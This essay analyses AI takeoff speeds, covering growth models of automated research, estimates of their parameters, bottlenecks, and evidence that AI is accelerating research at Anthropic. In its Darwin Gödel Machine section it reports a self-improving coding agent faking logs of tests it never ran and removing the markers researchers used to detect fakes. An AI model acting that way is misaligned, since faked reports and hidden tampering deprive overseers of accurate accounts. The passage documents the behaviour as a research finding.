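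Hanson doubts that any single innovation is big enough to start a local explosion. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with occasional larger ones, and that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't "lumpy" in any field. If AI advances in the same way, a team that makes one discovery gains only a small lead, and its rivals make discoveries of their own. Hanson also said in that conversation that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast looks less plausible now, but his argument about small steps doesn't depend on it.

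Altman's smooth curve is much closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's. But small steps can still add up to a fast takeoff if every laboratory uses AI to speed up its research. The leading laboratory might then get far ahead without any great discovery. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. With a four-month lead, the leading system is 26% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, but sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month.

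### How long is a slow takeoff?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by how long it takes to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom describes the speed as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises with ability, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff less likely than the other two.

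By this scheme Altman's takeoff is probably moderate, since his dates don't allow for the several decades a slow one would take. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff would give people some chance to respond, but mostly through existing institutions, because there would be little time to set up new ones.

Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, measured takeoff from an earlier starting point. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he put the chance of takeoff in less than three months at about 10%, less than a year at 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%. He warned that the numbers were still changing and not robust. On these estimates, there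 is about a 20% chance that takeoff would last ten years or more, as a really gentle one would have to.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Davidson thought people were wrong to call this sort of takeoff "slow". The essay compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

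### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the leading gradualist with a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano argues mainly that a crude version of a technology usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build. If a crude general AI would have almost as much impact as a polished one, it will already have transformed the economy by the time the polished one arrives. The same goes for self-improvement, since a cruder AI can also help improve itself, only more slowly. Christiano thinks this argument fits the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

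The best counterargument to a gradual takeoff that Christiano knows of compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't do science at all, even though the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards. If early AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use until shortly before it became overwhelming. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Altman's essay never raises the comparison.

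Christiano made the disagreement testable by defining slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate doubling takes more than 23 years. Even China averaged only about 10% a year over the three decades of its boom.

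A "slow" takeoff would therefore compress more than two decades of ordinary global growth into four years. Christiano expected a world where "everything is already going crazy" before the most powerful systems arrived. Altman's thesis is gentler than what researchers call a slow takeoff. He gives no figure for growth, but output would presumably have to grow much more slowly for the 2030s to be "not wildly different" in the ways that matter most.

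The test has a weakness, which *A slow takeoff might still look fast* sets out. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could keep AI from having much effect on output until just before it becomes transformative. Imagine an AI sector that makes up 0.1% of the world economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output rises by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The first twelve months in which output doubles begin early in the third year, when output is only about a quarter above its level four years before. The AI sector has followed a perfect exponential throughout, and yet the takeoff counts as fast. (If the sector merely doubled every year, the takeoff would count as slow.)

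By December 2026, neither kind of doubling in world output had occurred, so we cannot yet use Christiano's test to tell whether the takeoff is slow or fast. Anyone who wants an earlier answer has to look at research itself.

### The research loop as an equation

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed what would happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely while the stock of chips stayed the same. This is the software loop, in which, as Forethought defines it, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software techniques. The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

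dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 52%, because they duplicate some of each other's work and get in each other's way. The other parameter, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays fixed, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate by about 29%.

When AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. If A measures software efficiency, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare the two exponents using the ratio r = λ/β. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

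The table shows four cases, all with a β of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| λ | r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 13.9 years | 22 months | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | 12 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 years | 6 months | about 15 years |
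| 1 | 2 | 3.3 years | 16 days | about 3.4 years |

When λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The lengths form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. When λ is 1, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the sum is about 3.4 years. Both cases are hyperbolic, but in the first, people would see progress speed up only gradually for most of a decade.

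The ratio r shows whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, r is again 1.2, but the difference between the two parameters is twice as large, and all the doublings fit into less than eight years instead of 15. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also crosses 1 when λ equals β but generally differs from the ratio.

### Estimates of r

The fullest attempt to weigh the evidence is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Chan and Winter's co-authors include Davidson and Eth, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Altman's company. They warn that an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. They agree with Altman about the past, describing the progress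 of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and argue that automated research could end that steadiness.

Chan and colleagues base part of their case on an estimate of how many human researchers AI could match. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as a human expert and costs no more to run than today's systems.

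How much those millions would speed up progress depends on r. The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for how fast software improvements reduce the computing power needed for training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the series continues, the formula reaches infinity less than two months later. They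 don't believe this last result, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

The value of λ is suspicious because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. The model's usual assumption about duplicated work requires a λ of 1 or less. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This difference is modest, so the result depends much more on whether r is right.

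The estimates of r may be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, and some gains that look like better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance much more at large scale than at small scale. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on growing computing power. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat greater ability as if it were only a larger number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may find what any number of mediocre ones would miss. Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort, the number of people publishing in a field, could be wrong in either direction.

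Another difficulty is that nobody has tested these equations at such speeds. Economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Chips, weak links and waiting

The idealised loop assumes that more AI researchers always means more research, but researchers need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, additional AI researchers eventually end up waiting for the same machines. Effort then stops rising with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(−β). With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, whatever the value of λ, so growth keeps slowing even in the case where all the doublings previously fit into 3.4 years.

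If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate, the same bottleneck produces a steady exponential, with A growing r times as fast as computing power. This matches Altman's smooth curve and, unlike the steady exponential at r = 1 in the table, doesn't require λ and β to be exactly equal. But the smoothness again depends on his investment loop.

Nobody knows how tight this bottleneck is. An analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which Chan and colleagues discuss, suggests from limited data that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. It is less clear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, but researchers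 already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI could help them do it better.

Chips are an example of what the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls a weak link. When production needs many tasks and none can easily replace another, the slowest tasks limit total output. If a task that accounts for 2% of the work became instantaneous, the whole job would speed up by only about 2%. If AI did half the work of research instantly, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

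Going from no automation to 50% speeds up progress less than going from 90% to 95%. Weak links therefore keep the early stages gentle, but if AI goes on to take over the remaining tasks, most of the acceleration comes near the end. Some tasks may never be automated, which would limit the speed-up. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research sets off an explosion despite bottlenecks. They also say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard and how much those tasks would slow progress.

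The research institute Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in GATE, a model it released in 2025. In the model, investors pay for chips and AI research, the resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. Building up capital quickly costs more than building it up slowly, so growth doesn't jump immediately. Such delays make a takeoff more gradual but don't necessarily prevent one. Standard growth models, including some with investment delays, predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks.

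The last bottleneck is time. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and no number of AI researchers can learn from a run that hasn't finished. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Chalmers's faster case, in which every generation takes half as long as the last, meets that condition. If the cycles instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and growth never reaches infinity. The same is true if cycles have any minimum length, no matter how much each one achieves.

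Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, and become exponential again when generations can get no shorter. Eventually it would level off at some ceiling.

Ord's account is consistent with the exponential growth Altman describes, but that growth may not be gentle. If every cycle improves A by 20%, A roughly doubles in a year with three-month cycles and grows about ninefold with one-month cycles. Both curves are smooth exponentials, and the transition between them could also be smooth. Companies may also find ways around long training runs, for instance by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

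### Parameter values for a gentle takeoff

Altman doesn't put a number on "gentle", so any threshold is a choice. Suppose it means the pace of AI progress at most doubles in ten years, with research fully automated and the stock of chips fixed. Then r must stay below about 1.15 if the doubling time starts at 12 months and β is 0.5. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and β is 1.01, the values Chan and colleagues use, r must stay below about 1.03. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are higher than that, though only one of their three intervals excludes it.

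Values of r below 1 suit the thesis better, provided that companies keep adding chips. More chips and better software then both enlarge the AI workforce, and software quality, A, eventually grows exponentially at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power doubles every year and r is 0.5, software quality also doubles every year. If r is 0.8, it doubles every three months. So even when r is below 1 and the loop cannot explode, takeoff is gentle only if r is well below 1 or the supply of chips grows slowly.

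If r is clearly above 1, something outside the basic loop has to keep the takeoff gentle. Experiments might need ever more chips, important tasks might be hard to automate, or each training cycle might have a long minimum duration. Software quality might also have a ceiling low enough to end the acceleration early, though it would have to be high enough to allow the superintelligence Altman expects. Even if none of these limits held, adoption could be slow, and Axios notes that a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change how most people live.

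The smooth progress Altman remembers doesn't help choose between these possibilities. While people did the research, their numbers and computing power were growing, and steadily growing effort produces steady exponential progress whether r is 0.5 or 2. The difference appears only once AI supplies most of the effort. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

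## Had the takeoff started? Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In June 2025, Altman announced that the takeoff had started, on the grounds that AI was already helping people build better AI. Such help can fall well short of a takeoff. A tool can save researchers time without speeding up AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power and on work the tool cannot do. It can also speed up progress while people still choose every goal and check every result. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense requires AI to keep improving AI with little human help. There are therefore three questions: whether AI helps researchers, whether it speeds up progress, and whether it can keep improving AI without people.

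### A machine that edits its own program

Nine days after the essay appeared, Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Past the event horizon?*, that new research might support Altman's claim. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, had built a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts as a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software. The researchers run the agent on a benchmark, then have it read the logs of its own attempts, propose one change to itself and rewrite its Python code to make that change. They test the new version and repeat the process. Every version that still works goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than the version it came from, and the agent may pick any of them to modify next. A change that looks useless at first can therefore lead to a better version later.

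After 80 generations, the system's score on SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20% to 50%. On another test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, while the best agent that people had designed for that test scored 16%.

The procedure improved the program around the language model but did not train a better model. The changes were general enough to still help when the researchers swapped in a different model. However, a higher score was not always a real improvement. The machine sometimes faked logs of tests it had never run, and when the researchers rewarded it for reducing this, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect fakes.

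Altman had claimed only a "larval" loop, so the experiment supports a bolder claim than his, though on a small scale. It does not measure whether AI research as a whole was speeding up.

### "Two or three times more productive"

Altman's own evidence is that "we already hear from scientists" who say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. He cites no survey, and scientists who describe their work to the head of an AI company are unlikely to be typical.

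Robin Hanson asked why, if scientists had become two or three times as productive, their wages had not risen as much. By his supply-and-demand reasoning, employers competing for workers should bid wages up to the value of what an extra worker produces, so if scientists really produce three times as much of value, their pay should eventually follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the question to OpenAI's model o3-pro and published a summary of its reply in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. According to the summary, contracts and institutions hold pay in place, employers keep part of the gain, and wages can lag a technical shock by years. The model's guess was a wage rise of perhaps 10%.

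That is a fair answer if Hanson's objection is meant as a refutation, because the newest tools were only months old and universities don't revise pay scales that quickly. But Hanson's question does show that Altman never says what "productive" measures. A scientist who drafts code three times as fast has not tripled the value of a year's research if most of the year goes to other work.

Randomised trials can give better evidence than anecdotes, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one in early 2025. For each issue that open-source software developers had to work on, such as a bug to fix, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, the developers thought that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

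The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, and self-reports were the only evidence Altman offered. The trial does not show that AI was useless to AI researchers. It tested models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and Kwa attributes part of the effect to the developers' inexperience with AI.

### A faster pace, for another reason

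AI progress had sped up by mid-2025. One measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. That makes progress in 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate, though the measure is made up mostly of software tasks. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps and had thought even faster progress possible.

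The research institute Epoch AI found an earlier and larger change. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and the best score on it grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's longer analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. They were best described by two straight lines with a jump between them, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models.

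This fits Altman's claim poorly in two ways. A jump followed by a steeper line doesn't closely match "one smooth curve", although several gradually accelerating curves also fitted each individual measure well. The acceleration also came from a change in how people trained models, at a time when coding agents were too weak to have contributed much. The measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train on them directly. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

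### Eight times as much code

By 2026 the evidence that AI was helping researchers had become much stronger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day at the end of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. AI now writes almost all of that code.

Eight times the code is not eight times the research, and Kwa tried to work out what it does imply. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is

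Y = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and AI helped with nothing else, eightfold code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

If researchers produce eight times as much code, their total output rises to between about 2.7 and 3.1 times the old level, and this estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code substitutes poorly, thinking and planning limit progress, so researchers would move time away from coding, and they could have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding more than twenty times as fast. If code substitutes well, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough.

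The result depends more on how valuable the code is. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per issue when they used AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to about twofold. People may also be writing programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and adds that others at METR disagree.

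Staff surveys give higher numbers but are less trustworthy. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic employees was that their own output had quadrupled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic facts about the survey, including what the question was and how long people had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An outside estimate from the same spring, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

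When METR returned to the question, developers were so attached to their AI tools that it could not run another randomised experiment. It surveyed people instead, and they reported being about twice as productive with AI. Given the 2025 result, that number could be well off. Still, developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, and it would be strange if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code and saved its engineers no time.

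Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. By this formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in productivity. Anthropic was more cautious in April 2026, describing the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgment.

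### One laboratory at twice its old pace

Seven months later, the estimate had risen to a doubling. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest published look by an outsider at whether AI is speeding up its own development.

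Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

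Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", used this to estimate that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That agrees with simple arithmetic, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, which added to 1 gives 1.7. The estimate surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

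They then asked when AI could replace the best human AI researchers altogether. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace gave the second half of 2027. Among their existing model's simulated futures, those that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 gave a median date of February 2027. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. They all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The methods are not fully independent, because several of them start from METR's estimate.

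Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to what it implies about researchers. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
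2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings the required speed-up today to about ten times.

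Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times with their internal models, which fits Cotra's figure of ten. But Cotra's figure is roughly three times what Greenblatt's formula requires for a doubling, because the two make different assumptions about training compute and how fast ideas run out. People have judged such speed-ups badly before, so the staff's estimate can't be used to choose between them.

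### Did AI cause the doubling?

The case is weakest on whether AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its 80% figure. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Outside readers can check part of the evidence that progress sped up, but very little of the evidence that AI was the cause.

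The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still growing after METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Perhaps Anthropic merely got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

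METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Its estimate is 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it pools all developers' models, which is also consistent with a company catching up. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

If the trend line steepens again without a new training method, AI assistance becomes the likelier cause. A line that stays straight would be less conclusive, because by Cotra's third step AI might be doing more and more work just to keep the pace constant.

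Some readers have questioned the doubling. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a larger class of Claude model that first appeared in spring 2026. That jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out.

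The best score from any company on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That was above the trend and beat the previous best by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. One high score is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the best score always rises in steps as new models arrive. Anthropic's internal scores have been rising by about 29 points a year.

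The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a point gained near the top may not represent the same improvement as one gained lower down. Chalmers's remark about rescaling applies here too, since stretching a scale can turn steady progress into acceleration. Measurement is also getting harder, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

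Even so, AI is likely speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor clearly above 1. The code output, internal scores and staff reports all suggest a speed-up, and METR saw more evidence than it could publish. The figure of 1.7 is a best guess, and the pooled estimate of 1.4 suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less.

### Algorithms and chips

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. By his account, better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders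 have usually overestimated the number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, points out three unreleased models at the end of the curves. The one from November scores well above Fable 5.2.

If algorithms matter that much, the software loop can achieve more without new chips. Kaplan's account also supports METR's view that growth in training compute does not explain the doubling. But people were finding better algorithms long before AI could help them, so their importance is not evidence that AI is now finding them. Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It therefore remains unclear how much AI labour alone could speed up research, which is the question behind the estimates of r in the growth models.

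### Must a model rewrite itself?

Riemer and Peter would not accept any of this as a singularity, because they think today's AI cannot make itself smarter. Training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the weights stay the same while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had the same weights afterwards. To get a smarter model, people must start another training run, with data they have curated, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that models now generate training data, tune prompts and write the software around themselves, but they insist that people start every one of these loops.

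These facts are largely correct, but they count against recursive improvement only if a single model has to change itself. Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's requires that, since in both each machine designs the next. Engineers already use computers that run on older chips to design new chips, although no chip has ever rewired itself.

The same example shows that a loop between generations is not enough for a takeoff. Computers have helped to design computers for decades, but no intelligence explosion followed, because progress was still limited by the work people had to do. So we need to know how much of the work on the next generation of AI is done by the current one, and how quickly that share is rising. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate an Anthropic graph of the share of research tasks at different levels of automation, and project full automation of research in late 2027. This could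 happen even if models' weights stay fixed between training runs.

They do affect speed. If a model cannot learn on the job, its discoveries cannot make AI systems smarter until its successor is trained. Riemer and Peter have therefore explained why the loop might run slowly, but they haven't shown that it doesn't exist.

Having people start the runs matters more for control than for speed. Whoever starts a run can also decide not to, and starting a three-month run takes a person very little time. Other human work is slower. Axios reported in August 2026 that people at the leading companies still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing infrastructure, and that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. Jobs like these will limit the pace for as long as AI cannot do them well.

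### From June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 AI was helping some researchers with some of their work, but nobody had good evidence that it was making AI progress faster. To fit their model to the data, Lifland and colleagues later also tried a 1.2-fold AI-driven speed-up at one of the leading laboratories in May 2026. If that is about right, the effect eleven months earlier, with much weaker models, was probably too small to measure. Altman was right that an early form of AI helping to improve AI existed, but if he meant that it had begun to accelerate progress, his announcement was premature.

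The same statement is much better supported now. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

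AI now helps researchers a great deal, and at one laboratory it has probably raised the pace of progress by more than half. Takeoff has started there if the term means that AI is speeding up AI research, but not if it means that the cycle of AI improving AI can run without people, which it could not do as of December 2026. Kaplan still writes that developers "must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

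## Why daily life can feel normal, and who does not find it normal

By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by more than half, but most people outside the industry still lived much as they had a few years earlier. Altman treats such calm as typical of the singularity. He writes of today's AI that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it", and he expects much larger changes to feel manageable too.

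His essay runs together four reasons why people might barely feel a change:

1. Its impact is low. People use AI, but it makes little difference to what they get done.
2. Its impact is delayed. AI could make a great difference, but only after firms, laws and habits have changed to suit it.
3. Its impact falls on few people. Their lives change a lot, and everyone else's hardly at all.
4. Its impact is large and widespread, but people have grown used to it.

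Daily life can feel normal for four reasons, and different reasons can apply to different people at the same time. If AI has little impact, life may stay calm for good. If its impact is only delayed, the calm will end. If the impact falls on few people, those people aren't calm now. If people have grown used to a large change, how they feel is a poor guide to how much has changed.

### Speeding up the wrong step

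AI can do a task well and still change little if that task wasn't slowing the work down. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is common. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that earlier software made most workplaces more efficient, so AI tends to speed up steps that were already fast. The slow steps are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. Competition can also cancel the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write more filings, both clients may be no better off.

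Clinical trials are a well-known bottleneck of this kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but point out that trials take years. Suppose it takes three years to find a drug and nine to test it. If AI cut the search to a week, the drug would arrive after about nine years instead of twelve, and patients would notice nothing until then. Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, because regulators might be able to make testing faster. An impact that is low today may therefore only be delayed.

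Executives may also overestimate how much AI helps them. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived.

### Forty years of electric factories

The best-known case of delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little.

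A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so owners had to put the machines where the belts could reach them. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor, or with several that each drove a group of machines, and kept the belts. This saved some energy but left the work as it was. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* explains that owners could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials and work. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

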